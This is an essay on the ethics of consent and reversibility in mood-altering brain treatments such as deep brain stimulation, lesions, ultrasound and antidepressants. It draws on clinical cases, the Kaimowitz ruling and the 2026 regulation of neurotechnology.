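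Losing a concern is less mysterious than becoming a vampire, because most adults have stopped caring about something that once kept them awake, and a few drinks can put a worry out of mind for an evening. It is much harder to imagine not minding something you care deeply about now. A woman who pictures herself indifferent to her daughter's troubles is probably horrified, although she would feel no horror if she actually became indifferent.

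Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can still make such choices rationally. A woman can estimate how she would value each life after the change, partly from what other patients report, and then take a weighted average of her present and later values. Suppose, with our own numbers, that she now gives her present life 5 out of 10, and gives 2 to a life in which she no longer minds her bad marriage. After treatment she would give the old life 3 and the new one 9. If her present values have a weight of w and her later values have a weight of 1 − w, then

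present life = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w

treated life = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

The treated life scores higher if w is less than two thirds. Other patients can help her estimate the 3 and the 9, but they can't tell her what w should be. If the treatment would make her give her life a 9 however badly it was going, she has a good reason to set w high.

Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This seems sensible when deciding whether to have a child or move abroad, but curiosity is a weak reason to accept an intervention that might stop a woman from noticing that her husband is cruel.

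An adjustable device makes the choice easier because patients can try it before committing. If doctors then switch it off and ask again whether they want it, patients can decide with some knowledge of both states. Patients considering a lesion usually have to decide without that knowledge.

### Whether severe distress makes consent less free

Distress alone does not invalidate consent. Nobody thinks that a man with appendicitis cannot consent to surgery because he is in pain. His pain gives him a good reason to agree. Someone who has been desperate for ten years might accept almost any treatment, and one could argue that she is therefore not choosing freely, but having only bad options is different from being unable to judge them. If distress were enough to invalidate consent, doctors could never get valid consent from the people who most need treatment.

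An illness can still impair judgement. Depression may lead a patient to believe that nothing else will help, or that she deserves whatever the operation does to her. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* warns that anxiety, low mood, psychotic symptoms and cognitive impairment can all affect the capacity of people with Parkinson's disease to consent. Almost a quarter of them already have mild cognitive impairment at diagnosis.

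These are reasons to examine a patient's understanding, but not to presume that she lacks it. Her doctor could ask her to explain the operation in her own words, to say what she will do if it fails, and to say which of her present concerns she would be sorry to lose. If she gives much the same answers a month later, they probably do not come from one bad week.

Doctors know less about how stimulation affects later decisions. Beeker and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically studied whether it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. So they had to judge the risk to depressed patients largely from individual patients with Parkinson's disease.

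### Asking for a happier setting

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and generalised anxiety. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from a book by the journalist Lone Frank, tells his story. The man already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens and had come to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Synofzik, a neurologist, tried several stimulation settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

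| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage before he went home because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that a person's mood should be able to rise and fall. The man gave in, but soon stopped coming to check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

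It is hard to blame the stimulation for his request, since he made it at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, and had been able to tell that 5 volts was too much. He remembered feeling wonderful and wanted to feel that way again, which isn't obviously a sign of confusion.

The position of his electrodes, in the nucleus accumbens, is a better reason for suspicion, since stimulation there may increase "wanting" more than pleasure. Helen Mayberg told Frank that stimulating the brain's reward system will make people demand more and more current. Schlaepfer said he had never seen hypomania in the patients he stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, where too much current felt like too much coffee. Their electrodes were in a different place, so their experience can't establish why this man wanted more.

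Synofzik could have learned more by asking the man, at each setting, which voltage he wanted for the next month. If he had chosen 3.5 volts whether he was at 1, 3 or 4, it would be hard to attribute the request to his mood at the time. His requests would have looked more like a craving if every increase had made him want another.

Synofzik and his colleagues refused because they thought doctors need not go beyond established therapeutic levels when a patient wants it, not because they judged the man incompetent. They argued that patients do not decide how to set a pacemaker either. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. That is a fair point about how the man felt at 4 volts, but the man had tried that setting only briefly, so he was no expert on what several weeks of it would do to him. The researchers did not think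 raising happiness by stimulation was necessarily unethical, but they objected that it was expensive and that nobody had shown it to be good for people.

### Manic and mobile, or lucid and bedridden

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus. He had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight returned, but his movement became so bad that he was confined to bed, and they could find no setting that avoided both problems.

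*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two other patients who were luckier. New stimulator settings ended their hypomania, and they kept the improvement in their movement.

The Dutch man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent, and he chose the ward. He then went there under a legal commitment, as he had wished.

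His choice is unusually good evidence of what he wanted, because he preferred a state other than the one he was in. He had also been manic before, so he had some idea of what he was agreeing to, although he may have remembered the mania as more pleasant than it was. But he was choosing for a later self who would not be competent to reverse the decision.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that his decision had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, meaning which state felt more like his real self. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, considers such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony. The man may have decided as he did only because he preferred walking to lying in bed.

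### Approval after the change

The philosopher David DeGrazia and the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel give more authority to a person's opinion of a change afterwards than to her opinion beforehand. There is a good case for this, since a shy man may dread becoming outgoing and then be delighted once he has. If his earlier opinion always prevailed, he would have to stay shy because of a fear that the change would have removed. Merkel had earlier co-written a work defending the opposite view, that a change in personality is authentic only if the person approves of it beforehand.

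Schermer tends to agree with DeGrazia, Bublitz and Merkel, but attaches conditions. The patient must identify with her new traits or outlook, and know and approve of how she acquired them. She must not have been forced into the change, or manipulated into it without her knowledge. To decide about further treatment, she must also be able to understand and weigh the relevant information. Schermer thinks a patient who meets these conditions can autonomously choose to continue, even though the treatment has raised her mood. On this view, the request by Denys's patient could well have been autonomous.

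Schermer still does not think that Denys had to grant the request. Respect for autonomy allows patients to refuse treatment, but does not entitle them to any treatment they want. Doctors must still use their skills in the patient's interest, and those skills may be better used to treat people waiting for relief from serious illness than to keep one person happy.

### When the treatment changes the judge

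People could meet all of Schermer's conditions after taking a pill whose only effect is to make them glad they took it. They would meet them if they took the pill willingly, knew that it had made them glad, and were glad about that too.

A treatment that suppresses dissatisfaction could weaken the feeling that would lead a person to object to it. Her approval would then be circular evidence that the treatment was good for her, because it relies on her judgement, which the treatment may have impaired. Telling her how the treatment works does not solve the problem, because she may not mind that either.

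People can also be glad of ordinary choices they should not have made. Elizabeth Harman discusses such cases in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). A teenager who has a baby will probably be glad of it later, because she will love the child. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she was right to have a baby at that age. Similarly, a woman who has built a contented life around her implant may have good reason to be glad of that life, even if she would have done better to refuse the operation.

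Defenders of retrospective endorsement can reply that education and therapy also change the person who judges them. After five years of music lessons, a man approves of the lessons using standards he learned in them. If this made his approval worthless, people's approval of their own upbringing would be worthless too.

One difference is that the music student can argue with his teacher and may conclude after a year that the teacher is a fraud, whereas a woman who stops minding her debts because of stimulation has been given no argument to reject. Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, distinguishes indirect influences, such as an article or a talk with a friend, from direct ones, such as a drug or an electrode. A person's own mental faculties help decide how an indirect influence changes her, but a direct intervention bypasses them.

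This distinction is useful but doesn't settle whom to believe. Propaganda is an indirect influence, and a drug may lift a depression that kept a woman from thinking clearly. Leuenberger mainly asks whether people can still find personal meaning in their feelings after such a change. That also depends on how fast the change happens and what part the person plays in it.

People's approval of a treatment is better evidence in its favour if the treatment leaves them able to regret it. Many well-educated adults condemn their schools, so praise from others is informative. Leuenberger describes a man called Sam who lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos while taking Prozac for depression. Sam experienced this as a loss, although the style he had defended for years now seemed to him like an illness. He could evidently still find fault with what the drug had done. The disappointed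 patients in Amsterdam could also find fault with DBS, which makes their preference for having it more persuasive. The silence of lobotomy patients whose operations had gone badly is much weaker evidence.

### Asking in both states

Doctors can also ask a patient twice whether she wants the treatment, once with the device off and once with it on. The more the treatment itself makes people approve of it, the less the second answer adds to the first.

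Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of patients are better off with a treatment. With the device off, 80 per cent of these patients say they prefer to have the treatment, as do 30 per cent of the others. If the treatment has no effect on how people judge it, the percentages are the same with the device on. If it is strongly self-endorsing, they rise to 95 and 90 per cent. Assuming that the two answers are otherwise independent, the chances that a patient is better off with the treatment are:

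| With the device off, she prefers | With the device on, she prefers | Ordinary treatment | Self-endorsing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Treatment | 88% | 74% |
| No treatment | Treatment | 43% | 23% |
| Treatment | No treatment | 43% | 57% |
| No treatment | No treatment | 8% | 13% |

If a patient prefers the treatment both with the device on and with it off, her preferences support continuing as strongly as they can. But with a self-endorsing treatment, nearly all of that support comes from what she says with the device off. That answer alone would raise the chance to 73 per cent, and her agreement with the device on adds only one percentage point. If she prefers to be without the treatment in both states, her doctors should stop it, even if her family finds her easier to live with when the device is on.

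When a patient wants the device on while it is on and off while it is off, her answer depends on when doctors ask, so they should consider her reasons and not just her latest answer. Suppose she refuses the device while it is off because depression has convinced her that she deserves to suffer, and wants it while it is on because she can work again. The case for continuing is then stronger. But if she refuses it because she wants to stay angry enough to leave a violent husband, and wants it once it is on only because she no longer minds him, her refusal deserves more weight.

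If she has good reasons in both states, her doctors could look for a setting that she accepts in either. If no such setting exists and she has no illness to treat, the risks of the intervention are a reason to leave it off. In any case, they should do nothing permanent while her view differs between the two states.

A patient could also prefer whichever state she is not in. With the device off, she is miserable and wants it on again. With it on, she is calm but misses how much she used to care about her painting, and asks her doctors to switch it off. Her complaints help show what is wrong with each state, because neither state has made her approve of it. A lower setting might relieve enough of her misery while leaving her caring about her painting, or she might use the device only on some days. If neither works, she will have to choose the state whose drawback she can live with more easily,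 and try it for long enough that she isn't changing her mind every week.

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that mania can outlast the stimulation. Doctors therefore need to check that the effects have worn off before they treat a patient's answer with the device off as independent of the stimulation.

### Consent in a locked hospital

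A patient's preferences are also poor evidence if she fears what will happen if she refuses. In the early 1970s, American surgeons were still operating on several hundred people's brains a year to change their behaviour or emotions, but according to Gold (2017), nobody challenged psychosurgery in an American court until 1973. That challenge led to the Wayne County Circuit Court's ruling in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), which concerned a man the judges called John Doe.

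Doe had been in Ionia State Hospital since 1955. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering a student nurse and then raping her, but a court committed him without trial as a "criminal sexual psychopath". In 1972, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb of the state's Lafayette Clinic proposed a study of 24 such men. It would compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that acts on male hormones, to see whether either could control aggression. Doe was the only suitable candidate for surgery.

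He signed a consent form that warned of paralysis and death. The surgeons would first place electrodes in his brain, then destroy tissue only if the recordings showed an abnormality. Two committees that Rodin had set up approved the plan. Shortly before the operation, a lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz heard about it, told the *Detroit Free Press* and went to court. The state then cancelled the project, but because the clinic might try again, the judges decided to rule on whether a detained patient could consent to such surgery.

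The consent form said that years of conventional treatment had not enabled Doe to control his outbursts of rage. But Ralph Slovenko, a law professor who had sat on the committee that approved Doe's consent, writes in *Psychosurgery* that Doe had no violent outbursts during his confinement, though Doe felt that he had trouble controlling himself.

Two months before the trial, Doe said he would want the operation even if he were free, provided that tests showed it would help. He also called it a step towards release. In a separate ruling the court found his detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, and he withdrew his consent. Slovenko recounts that Doe said nobody had pressured him, but that he had agreed in order to seem cooperative and improve his chances of getting out. By then he had also read a book and several articles on psychosurgery and become more aware of the risks, so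 we can't attribute his change of mind to freedom alone.

The judges held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a detained patient's consent to experimental psychosurgery could not reliably meet any of these requirements. For 17 years other people had made nearly all of Doe's decisions, which had weakened his ability to make this one. Nobody knew enough about the surgery to inform him properly. He also depended on the hospital for everything from his release to a lamp in his room, so he could not refuse freely. A parent or guardian could not consent for such a patient either. The judges added that the operation could blunt his emotions and limit his ability to form new ideas, and that the First Amendment and the right to privacy protected his mind from this.

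The argument about knowledge is too broad. If uncertainty about an experimental operation makes informed consent impossible, free people can't consent to it either, and nobody could ever try a new operation. The argument about dependence is much stronger. The defendants cited letters from 13 other men at Ionia who did not want the surgery as evidence that inmates could refuse. The Wayne County Circuit Court replied that there was no sign anyone had tried to get these men to agree.

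Institutions can also benefit from a patient's calm. The judges cited the neurosurgeon V. Balasubramaniam, who recommended "sedative neurosurgery" to make patients "quiet and manageable". A hospital that wants quiet patients is badly placed to judge whether a patient wants to be quieter for his own sake.

Other courts need not follow *Kaimowitz*, which was a county trial court decision. The judges also limited it to the medical knowledge of the time, and said that detained patients might be able to consent to psychosurgery if it became an accepted procedure and there were suitable reviews. They held that detained patients could already consent to established brain operations. The ruling therefore does not decide whether a prisoner may accept an approved antidepressant, or an employee an ultrasound session that her employer pays for. But its reasoning is grounds for caution whenever the person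 asking for consent controls the other person's freedom or income.

The ruling also has the disadvantage that a detained man who wanted such an operation for his own sake could not have it, however carefully he had thought about it. A less restrictive rule would ensure that consent could not affect release. Paul Freund of Harvard Law School, whom the judges quoted, had suggested that prison experiments should never involve a promise of parole. That would remove one important pressure, though an inmate might still agree to please the staff.

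### Advance instructions and advocates

A person who expects a treatment to change her judgement can leave instructions for that time. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* explains that a patient agrees in advance to treatment or detention under stated conditions, and that others are to enforce the agreement even if she resists.

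The case for these contracts is strongest in bipolar disorder. Gergel and Owen (2015) point out in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that someone who knows mania will do her enormous damage may reasonably want people she trusts to treat her against her will. She has usually been manic before and seen the results. A woman considering her first treatment for dissatisfaction has no such experience, so her instructions rest on a guess about what she will be like afterwards. Mania also tends to pass, after which the patient can tell the people she trusted whether they acted rightly, whereas contentment from an implant might last for years.

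The law has given these instructions limited support. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* (2010) describes advance directives in English law as having the same status as a competent adult's present decision if they are clearly established and apply to the circumstances. But Gergel and Owen found in 2015 that there was no adequate way to draft a truly effective self-binding directive. A particular obstacle is that competent patients may ordinarily change their minds about treatment.

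An instruction written before the change can be useful without binding anyone. For example, a woman could write that if she has not visited her sister for three months, or has stopped opening her bank statements, her doctor should remind her of what she wanted and ask whether she still wants it. This would help more than "Stop if I am no longer myself", which is too vague. She should also record which changes she would welcome. Otherwise her doctor might mistake an improvement, such as no longer checking the locks 40 times a night, for a bad sign.

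She also needs someone to notice when the conditions apply, because she may see no reason to bring them up. An advocate could keep her instructions, meet her regularly and speak for her if she disagreed with the clinic. The advocate should gain nothing from her contentment, which may rule out her husband as well as the company that sells the device. In Michigan, Rodin had set up the committees that reviewed his own experiment, and the panel responsible for Doe's rights consisted of a law professor, a priest and an accountant. Robert Burt, one of the lawyers the court later appointed for Doe, was more independent. He argued that the state should either give Doe a chance at long-term psychotherapy or release him.

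### Overruling a contented person

An advocate may find that the woman now wants something different from what she asked for in her instructions. Philosophers have discussed a similar conflict in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin considers Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asks what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had refused treatment in advance for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thinks they should respect her refusal, because she made it when she could still judge what gave her life as a whole its value. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that this would sacrifice a woman who enjoys her life to concerns she no longer has.

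A woman who has lost only her dissatisfaction has a stronger claim than Margo to decide for herself. She can understand her situation, remember her old reasons and explain why they no longer move her. People also outgrow their earlier values without any treatment. A man who promised at 20 never to live in the suburbs should still be free to buy a house there at 45. On the other hand, following the woman's earlier instructions would take away her contentment but not her life, and with an adjustable device she could probably get the contentment back.

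Overruling her is easiest to justify if she can no longer understand what is happening to her, as when a manic patient can't see that he is ruining himself. It may also be justified if she has stopped caring whether her children eat. But suppose she knows her marriage is as bad as ever, can explain why she once wanted to leave, and still asks to keep the device on. Her old instructions are a good reason to ask her again, and to suggest a week with the device off before she answers. If she refuses the week off, her doctor may decline to turn the current up, but her old instructions alone would not justify making her miserable about her marriage again.

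## Reversing the change, and the rules on who decides

When doctors and companies call a treatment reversible, they often mean only that they can stop it. Stopping may not bring back a patient's earlier feelings and abilities, and even if it would, the patient may never want to stop. For example, a week with the device off can help a woman decide about her marriage only if her old feelings return during that week.

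| Method | Can doctors stop it? | Do earlier feelings and abilities return? | Will the person want to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | No | Some may, as the brain adapts | If she does, it is too late |
| Implanted electrodes | Yes, at once, though removing them takes surgery | Often within hours or days, but not always | She may see no reason to, and the current flows until somebody acts |
| Low-intensity ultrasound | Yes, each session ends by itself | Within weeks in the trials so far, but unknown after years of use | She only has to skip the next session |
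| Drugs | Yes, usually in steps | Usually over weeks, sometimes after withdrawal symptoms | Some people dislike the blunting and stop, others may not mind it |
| Gene editing | Usually not | Unknown | If she does, it is probably too late |

High-intensity ultrasound destroys tissue, so it belongs in the first row. Other methods have one part that doctors can stop and another they can't. In optogenetics, researchers alter neurons genetically so that light can switch them on or off. *Disembodied neurorights?* (2026) points out that the genetic alteration is irreversible, so a doctor could turn off the light but the patient would keep the altered neurons.

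The last column depends partly on what happens if nobody does anything. An electrode keeps delivering current until somebody switches it off or the battery runs out, whereas a course of ultrasound ends unless the person returns for another session. A woman who no longer cares whether she is treated will therefore continue to be stimulated if she has an electrode, but her ultrasound sessions will stop.

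### An off switch that nobody uses

Suppose a woman can turn her implant off with a remote control. She decides to try it for three months, then switch it off and think about leaving her husband if the marriage is no better. Three months later he still belittles her in front of the children. She knows this and remembers her plan, but his remarks no longer upset her, she is sleeping well, and she sees no harm in another three months. She has lost the feeling that would have made her switch the implant off, even though nobody has forced or deceived her and she doesn't crave the stimulation.

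If she wrongly switches the device off, she will probably feel worse and switch it on again. Wrongly leaving it on is harder to correct, because she feels no discomfort that might make her reconsider.

Many people with implants ask doctors to remove them. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers on removing neural implants, 26 of which mentioned a lack of benefit as a reason. Those patients could evidently still tell that something was wrong. However, nearly half of the 26 papers were about spinal stimulators, which doctors mostly use for pain, and patients can notice that an implant isn't relieving their pain without being dissatisfied with their lives.

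### When the current stops

O'Rawe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*, describe an American veteran with extremely severe OCD who improved steadily on DBS. When his battery began to run down, he switched the device off to save power. He relapsed completely within 24 hours and recovered when he switched it on again. Surgeons later gave him a rechargeable battery, but his symptoms still worsened within hours whenever it ran out.

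The researchers take these relapses as confirmation that the stimulation worked. They may be right, but he knew when the device was off and was already anxious about the battery, so fear of a relapse could have helped cause one. His reports also call for some caution. After an earlier course of therapy, his recorded symptom score dropped sharply, but he later said he had felt no better and had told the therapists what they wanted to hear because they were trying so hard.

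Another OCD patient stayed well after his stimulator's battery ran out. According to *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* (2020), his score on the Yale-Brown scale, which runs from 0 to 40, fell from 22 before stimulation to 3 after three months of it. Nine months after his operation he still scored 3, but at a routine check his psychiatrist discovered that the battery had been empty for a long time. The stimulation may have produced a change that lasted without it. Or his recovery may have owed more to the operation, or to his belief that the device was helping him, which he still held after the battery died.

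One man relapsed when he knew the current was off, and the other stayed well while he thought it was on. Two patients can't establish how much expectation matters, but if the patient agrees, doctors who want to learn from an off-period should not tell her exactly when it starts.

Long-term studies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Six-Nine Year Follow-Up of Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2016), symptoms had eased in five of six patients, and the sixth had the device switched off. Switching it off may have brought that patient's symptoms back, or it may have been switched off because it had never helped.

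In Parkinson's disease, stopping stimulation suddenly can be dangerous. Vooijs and colleagues found reports of patients who needed intensive care and nearly died. They also mention two patients from a separate study whose symptoms worsened severely after they could not afford an emergency replacement for their device. But doctors tend to write up the worst cases. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (2026) found that movement always got worse when stimulation stopped abruptly, but that most patients did not develop the dangerous withdrawal syndrome.

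It is harder to find out whether a person's ordinary feelings come back. None of the studies that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed had systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after doctors removed an implant. Even if a woman's feelings return in full, she may have lost options in the meantime. For example, she might regain her anger at her employer a year after the deadline for suing him has passed.

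### Coming off antidepressants

People who stop taking an antidepressant may feel dizzy, sick or anxious, or sleep badly. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) combined 79 studies and found that about 31 per cent of people had at least one such symptom after stopping an antidepressant, compared with 17 per cent of those who stopped a placebo. The drugs therefore seem to cause symptoms in roughly one person in seven. About 3 per cent of those who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms. Critics have objected that many of the studies followed people who had taken the drugs for only a few months, and that long-term users may have a harder time stopping.

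Withdrawal is easy to confuse with relapse, because both can involve anxiety and low mood. *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, 2021) studied relapse in 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, and the others were gradually moved to a placebo without knowing it. Within a year, 39 per cent of those who continued and 56 per cent of those moved to the placebo relapsed.

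This is a good reason to be careful about stopping, but 44 per cent of those who stopped did not relapse that year. A supervised attempt to stop is reasonable for many people who suspect that a drug has dulled them. They should wait for any withdrawal symptoms to pass before they decide how they see their life without the drug. They should also know that recovery may be incomplete. In 2019 the European Medicines Agency asked manufacturers to warn that sexual problems can persist after stopping certain antidepressants. Some patients report that emotional numbness persists too, though nobody knows how often this happens.

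### Rita Leggett's implant

A person can also lose a treatment that she wants to keep. In 2010, surgeons in Melbourne placed electrodes on the surface of the brain of Rita Leggett, a 49-year-old woman who had had epilepsy since birth. Christine Kenneally tells her story in the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). The implant recorded her brain activity, and a handheld unit warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure. This gave her time to take medication, and as a result she stopped having seizures. She valued the implant for what it let her do. It did not stimulate her brain, so it could not have made her fond of it directly.

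In 2013, NeuroVista, which made the device, ran out of money after spending $70 million. Surgeons took the implant out because nobody would be there to help if the battery failed or a lead broke. When Kenneally visited Leggett more than six years later and asked about it, Leggett began to cry and said, "I miss my device."

Accounts differ on how free Leggett was to refuse removal of her implant. Kenneally reports that she was grateful for everyone's sympathy and that they let her keep it as long as possible. The headline of Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* says she was forced to have it removed. Vooijs and colleagues write that she was reluctant, considered taking out a second mortgage to keep it, and eventually consented. These accounts could all be true, since a patient may consent to removal because the only alternative is an implant that nobody will maintain.

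The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed Leggett, thinks she and the device had together become a new person. On this view, the woman who agreed to the implant could not consent to its removal on behalf of the woman she became, so doctors have to ask again. They have to ask again even if she was still the same person, because removal is a second operation with its own risks, and by then she knew what the implant was worth to her.

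Hannah Galvin, who was in the same trial, hated her implant. It flashed up to a hundred times a day, correctly predicting tiny seizures that neither she nor her doctors had known about, and she became depressed. It is hard to see how she could have used so many warnings. She was very relieved when surgeons took the device out. Neither a rule that every implant must stay in when a trial ends nor a rule that every implant must come out would have suited both patients, because the first would have harmed Galvin and the second Leggett.

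Both keeping and removing a psychiatric implant can endanger the patient. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman with depression who felt that removal would take away the treatment that was keeping her alive. Another woman attempted suicide after implantation and said she no longer felt like herself. Her doctors wanted to remove the device, but she refused. In such cases it usually makes sense to try switching the device off first, because doctors can switch it on again if the patient gets worse. If the worry is only that the patient has become too content, there is little reason to take the electrodes out.

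Money often determines whether people can have an implant removed or keep it working. In one study, removing a DBS system cost $12,729 on average, and insurers may not pay for experimental implants. Ethicists disagree about what researchers owe to people who want to keep their implants. A post on the BMJ's blog argues that sponsors and researchers have a duty to maintain devices that support a person's mind. Others reply that nobody could afford to run trials if every trial included lifelong care. Sponsors could partly meet this objection by setting aside money before the first operation for removal and a fixed number of years of maintenance.

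Liam Drew reported in *Nature* in 2022 that more than 700 people who had received a stimulator for cluster headaches lost technical support when the company that provided it, Autonomic Technologies, collapsed.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest safeguard is a trial period with an end date, after which the treatment stops unless the woman and her doctor both renew it, so she doesn't have to feel dissatisfied in order to stop. For a healthy volunteer, the device could switch itself off on the agreed day. That would be cruel to the veteran with OCD, so in serious illness the end date should prompt a review while the device stays on. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) describes a milder version for research, in which participants periodically receive new information and reconsider whether to take part.

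She and her doctor can also set limits beforehand. Clinicians can already restrict how far a patient may turn up the current with her own remote control. This helps with a patient who keeps asking for more, but not with one who is happy to stay at the same setting. For her, the limit should be based on what happens in her life, such as a date by which she expects to have dealt with her debts.

Scheduled off-periods go further, because they let her reconsider without the current. But they can cause relapses, and a depressed person may turn down a treatment that helps her. We can estimate when off-periods are worth these risks by reusing the invented figures for a strongly self-endorsing treatment. With the device on, 95 per cent of people who are better off with it want to continue, and so do 90 per cent of those who are not. With the device off, 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent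 of the second want to continue. Suppose a clinic follows the wishes of 100 patients. It makes a mistake if it stops treating someone who is better off with the device or continues treating someone who is not.

| Patients who are better off with the device | Mistakes if the clinic asks with it on | Mistakes if the clinic asks with it off |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 56 | 26 |
| 60 of 100 | 39 | 24 |
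| 80 of 100 | 22 | 22 |

If more than 80 in 100 patients are better off with the device, asking them whether to keep it while it is off leads to more mistakes than asking while it is on. Off-periods are therefore better suited to a mood device for healthy people, many of whom may gain nothing from it, than to an electrode that has clearly relieved someone's severe depression.

The two ways of asking also lead to different kinds of mistakes. In the bottom row, if the clinic asks people with the device on, 18 continue a treatment that is bad for them and 4 stop one that is good. If it asks with the device off, 6 continue wrongly and 16 stop wrongly. People who stop wrongly can change their minds, whereas those who continue wrongly may never want to. But if stopping could lead to suicide, a clinic should accept many more wrong decisions to continue in order to avoid wrong decisions to stop.

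Finally, someone whose mood the device does not affect should take part in the review, as Denys did informally when he switched off his patient's happiness. The advocate who keeps the woman's written instructions could fill this role, and the clinic could agree not to raise the current unless the advocate approves.

Researchers have tested only one of these rules, off-periods, to any great extent, and they did so for another purpose. In the Amsterdam depression trial, they switched devices on and off to find out whether the current relieved symptoms, and some patients couldn't tolerate being without it. Researchers did something similar with drugs in the British antidepressant trial. No trials seem to compare end dates, agreed limits or independent reviewers with ordinary care. Researchers could take patients who can safely have the device off and randomly assign them to decide about renewal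 either with it on or after two weeks with it off. A year later, they could check who had changed their minds and whose circumstances had improved.

### What the law covers in late 2026

Much of the new law on neurotechnology protects the information that devices collect from the brain, so a company that makes someone content without recording anything may not breach those rules.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance for national policies. According to a guide from the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO, it applies to devices that influence brain activity as well as those that measure it, so it covers altering mood. It asks governments to guard against manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the dopamine reward system, and to ensure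 consumer devices have simple opt-out features. It also says that workers must be able to opt out at any time and that nobody may use neurotechnology to force people to conform. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that governments should ban any pressure on people to enhance themselves and should decide which kinds of enhancement are acceptable.

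These provisions would help a worker whose employer wanted her to wear a calming headset. They would be less help to the woman with the remote control, who can opt out at any time but doesn't want to.

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that lawmakers protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. As worded, the amendment therefore covers altering mood. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* (Inglese and Lavazza, 2021) quotes a separate, more detailed bill in the version that the Chilean Senate approved in December 2020. That version included a right to "voluntarily control the functions of any devices connected to one's brain". This right would be useful to someone in Leggett's position, but it would not cover the cost of a new battery. The bill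 had not become law when Chile's Supreme Court first applied the amendment in 2023.

The case concerned a headset that records brain waves, made by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought one and objected to how the company stored and used his recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the Chilean authorities to examine whether the headset complied with the rules. Because the headset only records, the judges did not have to decide what the constitution requires of a device that changes how people feel.

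The European Union regulates some brain stimulators even if nobody claims that they treat an illness. Its 2017 Medical Devices Regulation lists products without a medical purpose that must meet medical-device standards, including equipment that applies electrical currents, or magnetic or electromagnetic fields, through the skull to modify the activity of neurons. In 2022 the European Commission placed these stimulators in the highest risk class. The rule clearly covers a stimulator of this kind that alters mood, because it does so by changing brain activity.

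It has two gaps. First, the list as worded leaves out ultrasound, which is neither a current nor an electromagnetic field. It therefore would not cover a helmet of the kind Nudge hopes to sell if the company made no medical claims for it, though the Commission can extend the list. Second, the manufacturer of a product without a medical purpose must show that the device is acceptably safe and performs as intended, but does not have to show a clinical benefit. A stimulator that safely made people feel content, as intended, could pass however badly their lives were going.

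Under American law, medical devices include products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, so a mood stimulator could count as one even if its maker does not claim that it treats depression. The Food and Drug Administration does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products marketed only for general wellness, such as helping people to relax. Its guidance, revised in January 2026, does not extend this leniency to implants. The 2019 version gave a brain stimulator for improving memory as an example of a product too risky to qualify, and the same reasoning would presumably apply to one for improving mood. A headband that measures brain waves and plays soothing sounds might well qualify.

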